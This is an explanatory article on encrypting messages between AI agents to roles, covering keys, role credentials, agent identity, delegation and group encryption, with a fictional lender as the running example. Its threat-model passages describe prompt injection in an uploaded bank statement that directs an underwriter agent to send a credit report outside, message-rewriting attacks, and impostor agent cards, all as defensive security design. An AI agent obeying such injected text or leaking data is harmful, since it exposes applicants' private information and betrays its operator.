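# Role-based encryption of messages between AI agents

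## What it means to encrypt a message to a role

Encrypting a message to a role means that only agents holding that role, such as underwriter or compliance officer, can read it, no matter which agents and servers relay it. A role is a named set of duties and permissions that one or more agents can hold. The sender chooses the role and does not have to know which agent will do the work.

Before there were AI agents, engineers built versions of role-based encryption for office email, files in cloud storage and group messaging, and most of the evidence about its drawbacks and failures comes from those systems. Researchers have built and tested it for AI agents only a few times. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes the study of security among interacting AI agents as "neglected and scattered across disciplines" and notes that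 cryptographers' usual threat models leave out autonomous agents that talk in free-form language. Findings about ciphers from the older systems can be applied to AI agents quite safely, since a cipher works the same way whoever holds the key. Findings about how key holders behave are much less reliable for agents, because a stranger can use an email to persuade a language model to do things that no email could make a mail program do.

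### Agents, orchestrators and brokers

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts towards a goal. It reads input, picks a next step, calls tools such as a database search, and writes messages. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a network of two or more such agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact by messages or through a shared environment. Many of these systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job into parts and hands them to other agents. Many also have a message broker, server software that accepts messages, keeps them in queues and delivers them. The broker needs an address to deliver a message, and the orchestrator needs to know what kind of task the message belongs to, but often neither needs the contents.

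*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few systems of this kind tested on AI agents and gives a loan application as an example. Agent 1 needs the applicant's credit score and Agent 5 can supply it, but the request and the answer pass through Agents 2, 3 and 4. All three can read the score if it travels as plain text. Agent 5 can prevent this by encrypting the score so that only Agent 1 can decrypt it. The intermediaries still relay the message, and the loan decision goes ahead as before.

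An appendix to the same paper describes a loan chain of five agents: a loan decision agent, a credit gateway, a bureau network, a bureau agent and a database agent. The bureau network may misread routing rules that depend on billing tiers, and so send a customer's personal details to a bureau agent that should not have them. If the database agent picks the wrong person's record because two names look alike, all five agents can retain that record in their long-term memory or audit logs, leaving it exposed after the message is gone.

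An agent that relays a plain-text message can read it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) measured how often AI agents pass data to the wrong agents in ordinary work, with no attacker present. The study ran 485 scenarios under several arrangements, from a pair of agents to a group of ten peers, and monitored seven channels, including messages between agents, shared memory and tool calls. Disclosure to unauthorized agents present only in the larger arrangements rose from 0% to 52.2%. The 0% is true by construction, since the two-agent baseline has no added agents to leak to. The rate at which protected values surfaced at all is more informative. It stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, so adding agents changed who received the data far more than how much was disclosed. These percentages will not transfer to any given deployment, because the choice of software framework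 alone produced a 150-fold spread in leakage.

Encrypting a message to a role would only partly prevent data from reaching agents that shouldn't have it. It helps when an intermediate agent only carries the message and doesn't need to read it. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's example, however, a user gives a value to agent A, which may have it, and A forwards it to agent B, which may not. A has already read the value by then, so encrypting the user's original message doesn't restrict what A writes next.

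Leaks of this sort are easy to miss. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents built on language models, notes that end users never see the messages between agents, and that when the agents belong to different organisations, each party sees only its own side of the exchange.

### Locking the connection and locking the message

Most software already encrypts its traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS protects one connection between two machines. The receiving machine decrypts the message and, if it has to forward it, opens a new connection and encrypts it again. In the credit-score example, the score would cross four protected connections and be in plain text on the three machines between them.

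Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRROR* that agents often communicate through third-party gateways and brokers that legitimately end the TLS connection, so these intermediaries can read and change the messages. Queues raise the same problem. Amazon Web Services' security guidance, *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*, warns that transport encryption stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue. It also advises customers to encrypt the queues themselves. This prevents someone who steals the stored copy from reading it, but the queue service does the encrypting and decrypting, so it still handles the plain text.

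In message-level encryption, also known as end-to-end encryption, the sender encrypts the message itself once, relays forward it still encrypted, and only the final reader decrypts it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends TLS for all traffic between agents and a further layer of message-level encryption for sensitive contents, in a standard format such as JSON Web Encryption, so that proxies and load balancers cannot read them. The address has to stay outside this inner layer so that the broker can deliver the message. The broker therefore still learns who wrote to which role, and it also learns when and roughly how much they wrote.

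If the inner layer of encryption prevents an orchestrator from reading a message, the orchestrator also cannot summarise it, check it for mistakes or notice that it belongs to a different customer. When agents communicate directly, there is no relay for that layer to keep out. AWS considers transport security with authentication typically sufficient for direct communication between agents in one trust zone (a group under the same security rules). This is a vendor's judgement, given without measurements, but the reasoning is sound as long as the path really is direct.

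### Keys, wrapping and signatures

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message. It is fast and handles messages of any length, but the sender and the reader must already share the key. Giving every agent the same key would meet that requirement, but AWS lists this among common mistakes because exposing that key would affect every message in the system.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. A sender can therefore write to a reader without sharing a secret with them first. Public-key encryption is slow, however, and the common methods accept only short inputs.

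Practical systems combine the two, an arrangement known as hybrid encryption. To send a message $M$ to several readers:

1. The sender generates a fresh random symmetric key $K$, the content key, and encrypts the body once: $C = \mathrm{Enc}(K, M)$.
2. For each intended reader $i$, the sender encrypts the content key under that reader's public key: $W_i = \mathrm{Wrap}(pk_i, K)$. This step is wrapping.
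3. The sender transmits $C$ together with all the wrapped keys.
4. Reader $i$ recovers the content key with its private key, $K = \mathrm{Unwrap}(sk_i, W_i)$, and then the message, $M = \mathrm{Dec}(K, C)$.

The sender encrypts the long body only once, and only the number of short wrapped keys grows with the number of readers. Each message has its own content key, so a leaked content key exposes only that message.

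Encrypting to a role changes how the sender wraps the content key. The sender can look up which agents hold the role at that moment and wrap the key for each of them, or wrap it once in a form that every holder of the role can open. The first method requires an up-to-date list of holders at the time of sending. The second requires a way to give each holder a suitable decryption key and to deal with the key of an agent that has left the role.

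Encrypting a message to a role does not show who wrote it. Anyone can use a public key, so a broker could replace a genuine credit report with a false one and encrypt it to the underwriters. A digital signature lets the underwriters detect the substitution. The sender computes a short value from the message with a private signing key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the signing key signed exactly these bytes. A plain hash, which is a fingerprint of the message that anyone can compute, does not provide this protection because whoever alters the message can compute a new one.

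Lun and colleagues built an attacker that rewrote messages in transit between AI agents, and it succeeded on 100% of code-writing tasks in an undefended three-agent chain. They reconstructed the attack from a published description and treat the exact baseline rates as only indicative. They say developers might avoid signatures because someone has to issue, store and replace private keys inside agent frameworks, whose components tend to leak what is in their context. Their defence sends copies of the message, or of its hash, by several routes and accepts the version that arrives by a majority of them. This protects against alteration but does not keep the message secret, so it cannot replace encryption.

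### Roles and permissions

Organisations have long used role-based access control to decide who may read what. It uses two mappings. The first assigns people, or here agents, to roles (agent 14 is an underwriter), and the second assigns permissions to roles (underwriters may read credit reports). An agent $a$ has a permission $p$ if $a$ holds some role $r$ that carries $p$. This makes access easy to maintain, because when a lender adds an underwriter, an administrator can change one entry in the first mapping without changing any documents.

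Usually, a trusted server stores which agents hold each role and what each role may read, and it checks both at every request. Role-based encryption puts the second mapping in the message itself. The sender encrypts a credit report for the roles that may read it, and any agent with a working key can then read it without asking the server. Someone still has to decide outside the message which agents hold each role, for example that agent 14 is an underwriter, and the encryption protects the report only if those decisions are sound.

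The role authority is the person or service that decides which agents hold a role. It also signs role credentials, which are checkable statements that a particular agent holds a role for a stated time. Some schemes also have a key authority, which creates the decryption keys for roles. One service may do both jobs, but deciding who counts as an underwriter is a different power from creating a key that decrypts messages sent to underwriters.

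### A lender with twenty agents

The examples that follow use an imaginary lender that runs 20 AI agents and one message broker. The lender wants only underwriters and compliance to be able to read credit reports.

| Role | Number of agents | May read credit reports |
|---|---:|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | No |
| Intake | 10 | No |
| Underwriter | 6 | Yes |
| Compliance | 2 | Yes |
| Auditor | 1 | No |

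That makes 8 readers. The other 12 agents and the broker may carry a report or keep a copy of it, but must not be able to open it. The auditor, for instance, checks the record of who sent what to whom without needing to know anyone's debts.

A tool made of ordinary code fetches a report from the credit bureau and immediately encrypts it to the two permitted roles. An intake agent then attaches the encrypted report to the applicant's file, the orchestrator assigns the file to an underwriter, and the broker queues and delivers it. The tool has to encrypt the report before the intake agent receives it, because if the agent's language model did the encrypting, the agent would have read the report even if the encryption worked.

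The lender also accepts that all six underwriters can open a report that only one of them will work on, whereas only Agent 1 could open the answer in the credit-score relay. In return, the fetching tool does not have to know which underwriter is free, and a second underwriter can take over if the first fails.

### Who might try to read the report

Five kinds of adversary matter to this lender. The conclusions below are based on how the cryptography works, not on trials with AI agents. They assume that the ciphers are sound and that private keys stay private.

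- An outside eavesdropper taps the network between machines. Encryption stops this one, and TLS alone would already be enough to hide the contents.
- A curious relay does its job properly but reads whatever passes through it. At the lender this could be the broker or the orchestrator. Encrypting to a role stops the reading, and it is the main reason for going beyond TLS. A relay that turns hostile can still drop or delay messages. Signatures expose any alteration, and a sequence number and timestamp under the signature let the reader recognise an old message sent again.
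- An agent without the role gets hold of the locked report, perhaps because the orchestrator misrouted it, or asks for a key while posing as an underwriter. Encryption stops this agent too, provided that keys go only to agents that the role authority has approved. A role label, which is an unsigned statement in a prompt, profile or message that an agent has a role, must never be enough to obtain a key.
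- A manipulated role holder has a genuine key and opens the report legitimately. Suppose an applicant uploads a bank statement with hidden text telling the underwriter agent to send the credit report to an outside address, a trick known as prompt injection. Encryption cannot stop the agent from obeying, because the agent already has the plain text. What encryption does is reduce the number of agents worth manipulating, from as many as 20 to 8. Limiting what those 8 can send out takes a separate control, such as a security wrapper: ordinary, deterministic code around the language model that encrypts and checks everything the model sends.
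- A dishonest authority abuses its position. The role authority can enter an impostor in the list of underwriters, and a key authority can make itself a key. Encryption offers no defence against either, since the impostor's key is valid by every test the system can apply. The lender can make the abuse harder by dividing the power among several services, so that one of them alone cannot create a reader.

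## Deciding which agents hold a role and proving it

The lender's credit reports are only as private as the process that hands out decryption keys. That process, enrolment, has seven steps:

1. Define each role narrowly, with only the permissions that one job needs. If "underwriter" also covered selling insurance to borrowers, every sales agent could open credit reports.
2. Name the role authority for each role before any agent starts.
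3. Give each running agent its own identity and its own key pair.
4. Check which program is actually running under that identity.
5. Issue a role credential that expires within minutes or hours.
6. Release decryption keys only to an agent that presents a valid role credential and proves that it has the matching private key.
7. Log every approval, check, credential and key release.

Many organisations fall short at step 3. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords that one program presents to another. A service that receives a shared key cannot distinguish an underwriter from an intake agent, so it has no basis for giving a decryption key to only one of them.

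### What a role attaches to

In the entry "agent 14 is an underwriter", agent 14 could be a language model, a configured program, one running copy of that program, or a task that copy does for someone. The choice matters when the program restarts, is copied or changes.

A role attached to the model covers far too many agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training) have the same identity at the model level. If the lender runs all 20 agents on one model, its intake agents would hold the underwriter role too. The model version is still useful as one condition for holding a role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks model developers to signal changes such as fine-tuning, so that deployers can check an agent again. A lender that rents its model over the internet depends on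 that signal because it cannot inspect the weights.

The configured program (its code, standing instructions and permitted tools) is closer to what a manager has in mind when approving an underwriter. However, one configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. If they all share a key, a leak from any copy exposes the role's messages, and the log cannot show which copy opened a report.

Attaching the role to a running instance solves both problems, because each instance has its own key and the lender can cut off one without affecting the others. But an instance ends when its process stops, so a restarted underwriter has no credential. *SoulAuth* (2026) separates a long-lived agent's identity from the process currently running it. The lender could likewise keep the manager's approval across restarts, with new keys and a new credential each time.

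A task is the narrowest choice. Agent 14 could open only the report for application 4417 this morning, which limits the damage if someone manipulates the agent through a document. But whoever assigns tasks then also decides which agents can read the reports. At the lender, the orchestrator assigns tasks. It is not allowed to read credit reports, but it could assign a file to any agent. The role authority therefore has to confirm that the agent is already an approved underwriter before a task assignment unlocks anything.

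Finally, an agent can use the role of the human it acts for. If it logs in with an employee's credentials, it gains every role the employee has, and the log records the agent's actions as the employee's. On-behalf-of tokens, a design from the OpenID Foundation, record the user and the agent in separate fields so that the log can distinguish them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a narrower grant that lists the human, the task, the tools, the permitted destinations for data, a budget and an expiry time. An agent may also keep working after the human's session ends, and the *Singapore Consensus* asks organisations to decide in advance whether the agent's credentials then expire, transfer or need fresh approval.

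For most systems, it makes sense to attach the credential to the running instance's key pair, issue it only to instances running the approved program and model version, and record the responsible human in it. If the data is sensitive enough to justify a new credential for each job, it is also worth limiting each credential to a single task.

### Checking what is running

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard that predates today's AI agents, gives running programs short-lived identities. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how a program obtains an identity document from a local interface and presents it to other programs, so nobody has to install a long-lived password. The two programs can then set up mutual TLS, in which each proves its identity to the other.

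SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, checks a program before issuing the document. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes two stages. First, a small SPIRE program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on. Then, when a local process requests an identity, the SPIRE program identifies the process through the operating system or the container software, so the process doesn't have to present a secret. Otsuka and colleagues list the properties that SPIRE can compare with its registered values, including the process's user account and the digest of its container image (a hash of the packaged code). A rogue process on the same machine therefore cannot obtain the underwriter's document just by requesting it.

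Six identical underwriters would match the same registered values, so the lender has to register them separately if it wants six distinct names in its log.

SPIFFE is mature for ordinary software. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among its users. It has two gaps for AI agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that the method relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure, so the lender could not use its own SPIRE server to check an agent on a credit bureau's machines. The more serious gap is that the check covers the packaged program, not what the model does afterwards. A prompt injection can redirect an underwriter agent just after it passes the check, without changing its code or its identity document.

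Hardware can strengthen the check on the program. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes tying a credential to a measurement of the code inside a protected area of the processor, so that a compromised process elsewhere on the machine cannot reuse the credential, although this too verifies only the code.

### Credential formats and who signs them

Three families of credential could carry or support a role:

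| Credential | Who signs it | What it proves | Includes a role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 attribute certificate | An attribute authority, here the role authority | The holder has certain attributes for a stated time | Yes |
| SPIFFE identity document | The identity server for that infrastructure | A process that passed the checks has this name and key | No |
| Verifiable credential | Any issuer that the checker trusts | The holder has the attributes that the issuer listed | If the issuer adds one |

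The X.509 attribute certificate is the oldest of these and the closest fit. *Secure Role Based Messaging* (Chadwick, Lunt and Zhao, 2004) uses it in a design for email between people in organisational roles. An ordinary public-key certificate links a person to a key, and a separate attribute certificate links the person to a role. Whoever checks the attribute certificate follows its signature back to a trusted root and consults a signed policy that lists who may assign which roles, so managers in different departments can each assign their own. The certificate format works unchanged for AI agents because the software that checks it needs only a name and a key.

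A SPIFFE document gives a process a name, such as spiffe://lender/underwriter/21, which identifies the process but does not prove its role, even if the name contains one. *Federating Trust Perimeters* says that SPIFFE "strictly solves authentication", meaning that it establishes who is connecting, not what they may do. If the lender's key authority read roles from these names, any engineer who could register names could also assign roles, even if nobody had decided to give them that power.

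Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) suit agents from different organisations. A DID is an identifier that an agent's owner creates and controls, and it comes with a document listing the agent's public keys. The agent also keeps verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about it from issuers, and shows them when asked. In *AgentDID* (2026), issuers sign credentials about an agent's model and tools, and the other party can also challenge the agent to prove something about its current state, such as its workload. A DID proves only control of a key. As Prakash observes, a verifier still needs an outside reason to trust the DID. Inside one lender, that reason is the role authority's signature, which an attribute certificate carries just as well and more simply.

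Whichever format the lender picks, the credential should include the agent's public key, and the agent should sign each request with the matching private key. Otsuka and colleagues contrast this with a bearer token, which works for anyone who copies it. Agents tend to leak what is in their context, so a role credential should be useless to anyone who steals it. The private key should be kept in the security wrapper, outside the language model's context.

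No finished standard combines these parts for agents, so builders today have to assemble them themselves. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards instead of inventing new ones. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted the draft and continues it under a new name. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards institute NIST asks for comments on a possible project.

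### Agent cards are labels

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025, is the best-known way for agents to find one another and delegate work. Each agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable profile at a fixed web address. Version 1.0 was frozen on March 12, 2026, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for builders (Ghumare, 2026).

According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must contain a name, description, version, network interfaces, capabilities, default input and output formats, and a list of skills. Signatures are optional, and the card has no role field. An agent can call itself "Senior Underwriter" in its name or skills, but that is only a role label. Ghumare adds that the protocol doesn't define what skills mean or provide a standard registry of agents.

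To sign a card, the operator removes default values and the signature field, puts the rest into a standard order, and signs the result. This lets a client detect any later change, but it doesn't show that the signer is honest or has authority over anything. The signature can include the web address of the key that verifies it, so an impostor can publish a signed card that points to its own key and pass the check. Ghumare's guide, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that signing protects the card's integrity and that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The foundation's description of signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification" is less accurate.

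Adoption of the cards is also poor. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish a card, but clients that follow the standard can read the cards of only ten.

The lender can still use agent cards to find agents, but its security wrappers should ignore any job title on a card and accept only keys the lender registered in advance. It is better for an agent to present its role credential when it asks for a key than to publish it on the card, because cards are public and clients may store old copies.

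### Keeping the role authority and the key authority apart

The email design by Chadwick and colleagues shows how to divide the work. Managers sign the certificates that assign roles. A separate key server has the private key of every role, and the people in the role never receive those keys. When someone opens a message, a gatekeeper checks the person's role certificate, takes the wrapped content key $W_r$ out of the message and sends only that to the key server. The server unwraps the content key with the role's private key and wraps it again for the individual reader $a$:

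$$K = \mathrm{Unwrap}(sk_r, W_r), \qquad W_a = \mathrm{Wrap}(pk_a, K)$$

The gatekeeper delivers $W_a$ with the message. During this exchange, the gatekeeper has the encrypted body but no usable key, and the key server has the content key but not the body. But in this design the gatekeeper also encrypts outgoing messages, so it sees them in plain text before encrypting them. The lender avoids this by having its fetching tool encrypt the reports.

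Separating the role authority from the key authority does not protect equally against misuse by each. A key authority that obtains stored messages can read them all on its own, so it should not have access to the broker's queues. Separation does not stop a dishonest role authority from enrolling an impostor, but it gives the lender a second log, controlled by someone else. If the impostor receives a key, that log will show a release to an agent that no manager remembers approving. The lender can also require two people to approve each change to the role list.

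Some products can undo the separation between the two authorities. Otsuka and colleagues report that version 1.21 of Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing secrets, lets an agent exchange its SPIFFE document directly for access to stored secrets. If a lender kept role keys in Vault, the Vault administrator would decide which identity gets which key and would therefore act as both authorities. The lender can keep the two jobs separate by requiring a credential signed by the role authority.

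### Sub-agents and delegation

Suppose an underwriting agent creates a sub-agent to add up the debts in a credit report. It could paste the report into the sub-agent's instructions, but then an agent that nobody enrolled would have read it. It could also share its own private key, but then the log would no longer distinguish the two agents. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for credentials that agents cannot transfer, which rules out sharing the key.

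A better method gives the sub-agent its own key pair and a narrower credential that lasts only as long as the job. Prakash built such a protocol for agents that call tools and delegate to each other. A person or system signs a token's first block, which sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations, three by default. Each agent that delegates adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent and gives a reason. A verifier rejects the token if any block allows more than an earlier one. For a short-lived sub-agent, the parent generates a new key pair and sets an expiry of a few minutes. Prakash prefers this to SPIFFE for brief tasks, arguing that SPIFFE takes too long to issue certificates.

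In Prakash's tests, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. Over ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds of an exchange that lasted about 2.7 seconds, so overhead is no reason to avoid signed delegation. The protocol rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each, and the repeats add little information because a signature check gives the same answer every time. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. The two they missed broke rules that ordinary tokens do not have, on delegation depth and stated reasons.

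Prakash's tokens authorise tool calls. Using them for decryption would require the lender's key server to check the chain of delegations before rewrapping a content key, and would require a permission as specific as "open the report for application 4417". Otsuka and colleagues identify this as an unsolved problem between organisations, because there is no production-ready standard for tracing such a chain and services lack a shared vocabulary for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another. Within its own company, the lender can define the vocabulary itself.

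The safest starting rule is that a sub-agent inherits no role. Either the parent's wrapper asks the role authority for a credential for the sub-agent, or the parent sends the sub-agent only the data it needs, such as a list of amounts without names. Otsuka and colleagues note that guidance from Singapore's cybersecurity agency likewise forbids agents to delegate privileges to one another without explicit authorisation.

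Role credentials must also be sent securely. Ghumare explains that under A2A an agent can pause a task to request authorisation, and that the credentials should reach it over a separate channel because every agent in a delegation chain can read what passes through the chain.

### One agent with two conflicting roles

The lender's underwriters approve loans and its compliance agents check those approvals, so an agent with both roles would check its own work. Auditors are not supposed to read credit reports, but an agent that was both underwriter and auditor could open them with its underwriter credential. The auditor's restriction would have no effect, because encryption can grant access to a role but cannot impose a ban.

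The standard remedy in role-based access control is separation of duty. The strict version forbids anyone to hold both roles. A looser version allows both but lets the holder use only one at a time. The email design by Chadwick and colleagues lets people with several roles choose which one to use.

Selecting a role works badly for a language model because switching from underwriter to compliance does not clear the agent's context or stored memory. The compliance check would begin with the underwriting reasoning still in view. The role authority should refuse a conflicting role to the same running instance and have the lender start a new instance with separate memory. This conclusion is based on how language models use context, not on a trial. Even with separate memory, two instances of the same model may miss the same problems, and no credential can prevent that.

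Chadwick and colleagues also have each sender sign with a personal key before the key server adds the role's signature. Agents should do the same, so that a loan approval shows both that an underwriter issued it and that the underwriter was agent 14.

### The Orange proposal

The most complete design for this kind of agent identity comes from the telecoms company Orange. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, October 2026) proposes giving every agent a decentralized identifier, verifiable credentials and a SPIFFE document.

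Each credential gives an agent permissions for a specific task, and the agent loses them when the task ends. Credentials never change after signing, so the issuer alters an agent's permissions by revoking the old credential and signing a new one. The agents keep their own credentials, while a permissioned ledger, a shared database that only approved members can write to, stores the identifiers, the issuers and a revocation registry. Anyone who checks a credential verifies the issuer's signature and looks up the credential's status in the registry. If monitoring software flags an agent as compromised, a program on the ledger can replace the agent's keys or revoke all its credentials.

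Orange has not tested any of this. Budzyn and colleagues call their study "primarily theoretical" and list as open questions whether the architecture scales and how it performs in changing environments. They also acknowledge that an agent whose access is being revoked may still open a new connection until the ledger confirms the revocation. Their design encrypts the connections between agents and signs the messages, so a builder would have to add a way to encrypt messages to a role.

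Task-specific credentials and a registry that every checker consults are good ideas for the lender, and neither needs a ledger. A ledger is useful when several organisations need a common record and none will let another run it. The lender has one role authority, which could publish its revocations in an ordinary signed database.

### A new underwriter's first credit report

The lender now adds a seventh underwriter, agent 21. The times and limits below are invented, and the procedure combines the parts described above.

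1. At 09:00 the head of lending approves version 3.2 of the underwriter program, running on a named model version, for up to seven instances. A second manager signs the approval.
2. At 09:05 the lender starts agent 21. Its security wrapper creates one key pair for signing and another for encryption. The private keys stay in the wrapper.
3. SPIRE confirms the machine and the container image, then issues an identity document to agent 21.
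4. The wrapper sends this document and its two public keys to the role authority and requests the underwriter role. The role authority checks the approval, the number of instances and the model version, and confirms that agent 21 has no conflicting role. It signs a credential that lists the agent, its public keys, the role and the responsible manager. The credential forbids delegation and expires at 09:36.
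5. At 09:10 the orchestrator assigns application 4417 to agent 21. The broker delivers the encrypted credit report with two wrapped content keys, one for underwriters and one for compliance.
6. The wrapper sends the underwriters' wrapped key to the key server, together with the role credential and a fresh signature over the request. The key server checks the role authority's signature, the expiry time, the revocation list and agent 21's own signature.
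7. The key server unwraps the content key, wraps it again for agent 21 and logs the agent, the role, the message number and the time. The auditor can read this log.
8. The wrapper recovers the content key, decrypts the report and verifies the signature of the tool that fetched it. Only then does it pass the text to the language model.

At 09:40 agent 21 receives another file. Its credential has expired, so the key server refuses the request and the wrapper has to return to the role authority for a new one. If the model provider changed the model at 09:20 and told the lender, the role authority finds a version that nobody approved and issues no credential. Agent 21 can still carry the new report but can't open it.

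## Encrypting to a role with ordinary keys and group keys

There are four ways to encrypt to a role with standard cryptography. A key server can unwrap the content key and wrap it again, as it did when Agent 21 opened its credit report. The sender can wrap the content key separately for every holder of the role. The lender can give all holders the same role key, or the holders of each role can form an encrypted group.

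Chadwick and colleagues rejected both separate wrapping and shared keys when they designed their role-based email system for office staff in 2004. They published the design without test results. Their objections also apply to AI agents, because the objections depend only on who has which key and when. Some are stronger for agents, since agents start and stop far more often than employees change jobs.

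### A wrapped key for every holder

The sender looks up the agents that hold the role and wraps the content key for each of them. If $H_r(t)$ is the set of agents holding role $r$ at time $t$, the sender computes

$$W_i = \mathrm{Wrap}(pk_i, K) \quad \text{for every } i \in H_r(t_{\text{send}})$$

At the lender, the fetching tool wraps the key eight times, once for each of the six underwriters and two compliance agents. Each agent keeps its own private key, and no central service can open the report. The lender only needs a trustworthy directory of role holders and their public keys.

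The email equivalent is a distribution list, which copies each message to everyone in a role. Chadwick and colleagues object that people removed from the role can still read messages they already received, while new members cannot read anything sent before they joined. Encrypting each copy for its recipient solves neither problem, and it doesn't cover the case where someone loses the role after a message arrives but before acting on it.

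Zhao and Chadwick, in *Evolving Messaging Systems for Secure Role Based Messaging*, say the problem with lists is that they determine who holds the role when the sender sends the message rather than when someone reads it. They add that everyone on the list gets a copy although only one person will act on it, and that the others don't see that person's reply unless it also goes to the list.

The timing problem is worse for AI agents because a restarted underwriter has a new key pair. If the lender restarts all six underwriters overnight, none of them can open the reports waiting in the broker's queue in the morning, even though the lender still has six approved underwriters. The fetching tool would have to send the reports again, or a compliance agent that kept its key would have to re-wrap them.

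Separate wrapping therefore works well when agents that are already running will read the message within minutes, but it is a poor choice for a queue that has to survive restarts.

### One key for the whole role

The lender could instead create one key pair for the underwriter role and give every underwriter a copy of the private key. The fetching tool then wraps the content key once for the role, $W_r = \mathrm{Wrap}(pk_r, K)$, and doesn't need the number of underwriters. A restarted underwriter gets another copy of the private key and can open the whole queue.

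Chadwick and colleagues object that the risk of disclosure grows with the number of people sharing a secret and with how often those people change. Someone who has left the role can keep using the secret until the organisation replaces it for everyone. They consider a shared private key acceptable if it stays in a hardware token that a manager can physically take back. They call a key in an encrypted file little better than a shared password, because anyone who has the file can copy it.

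A software agent can't hand back a token. The nearest equivalent is a hardware module that uses the key on the agent's behalf and never releases it. If several agents reach that module over a network and it checks their credentials before using the key, the module acts as a gatekeeper.

When several agents share a key, the auditor also cannot tell which of them opened a report. A thief who copies the key can open all messages to the role that are still in the broker's storage.

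### The Role Gatekeeper

Chadwick and colleagues keep the role keys on their key server instead. The gatekeeper in front of it, which they call the Role Gatekeeper, is a proxy between people's email programs and ordinary mail servers. A message from a user to a role travels as follows:

1. The user writes the message and chooses to sign it, to encrypt it, or both. The email program signs it with the user's own private key.
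2. The program sends the message to the gatekeeper with a flag requesting encryption.
3. The gatekeeper gets the role's public key from a directory, checks that the role's certificate is still valid, encrypts the message and passes it to the mail server.
4. The message waits in the role's mailbox. The people in the role don't have the mailbox password.
5. Someone in the role logs in to the gatekeeper under their own name and presents a role certificate. The gatekeeper checks it against the access policy and opens the mailbox for them.
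6. When that person opens a message, the gatekeeper sends its wrapped content key to the key server, which re-wraps the key for that person alone.
7. The reader decrypts the message with their own private key and verifies the sender's signature.

The system checks the role at step 5, when someone wants to read the message, so the readers are $H_r(t_{\text{read}})$, not $H_r(t_{\text{send}})$. At the lender, an underwriter that started five minutes ago can open a report queued since yesterday, and an agent that lost the role this morning can't open anything it hasn't already opened.

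The lender's fetching tool can encrypt the message at step 3 instead of the gatekeeper without weakening the rest of the design. Chadwick and colleagues gave the gatekeeper that job only for consistency with messages that a role sends.

Existing mail servers need no changes, because the gatekeeper uses the same standard protocols as any email program. A message broker for AI agents could also stay as it is. However, the lender's underwriters need the key server the first time they read each report, so if it fails, they cannot open new reports until it is running again.

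### What the gatekeeper's operator can read

An operator who runs the whole gatekeeper, including its key service, can read every message to every role. Zhao and Chadwick keep the role keys in one component and the encrypted messages in another, and conclude that nobody can read a message unless the two collude. But they describe both components as parts of the same Role Gatekeeper. If one administrator controls both, the separation protects against a break-in to one component but not against the administrator.

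A dishonest message handler could get around the division in a second way. The message-handling side also decides who may read a message, and the key service re-wraps the content key at its request. The handler could therefore name an accomplice as the reader and receive a wrapped key that the accomplice can open, even if the key service is honest. At the lender, the key server closes this gap by checking the role credential and the agent's signature itself. It must also take the reader's public key from the credential, not from the request.

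TrueWatch's *obs-agent Message Link Encryption* documents a current product for AI agents that is designed to let the operator read everything. Beak, a server between users and their agents, encrypts each message to the chosen agent's public key, and the agent encrypts its reply to Beak. Someone who intercepts the traffic sees only ciphertext and routing fields, but Beak decrypts the replies, stores the history as plain text, and offers search and audit. TrueWatch states that this is not full end-to-end encryption, though a buyer who saw only the encrypted traffic could easily assume it was.

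### One encrypted group per role

With Messaging Layer Security (MLS), the holders of a role form a group with a shared secret, which they replace whenever the membership changes. They need neither a role key nor a gatekeeper. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, 2023) specifies MLS for messaging applications, but it works for any program that can store keys.

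An epoch is a period with a fixed membership and one shared secret. All members derive the same message keys from that secret, so a sender encrypts a message once, however many members there are. Four kinds of message move a group from one epoch to the next:

- A KeyPackage contains an agent's public keys and credential. The agent publishes it in advance, so a group can add the agent while it is offline.
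- A Proposal suggests a change, such as adding or removing a member.
- A Commit puts one or more proposals into effect and starts a new epoch.
- A Welcome gives a new member the secrets for the epoch it is joining, encrypted so that only that member can open it.

The new epoch's secret combines a value from the previous epoch with a fresh secret from the Commit. A removed member has the old value but not the fresh secret, so it can't compute the new keys. A new member receives only the current secrets, so it can't read earlier messages.

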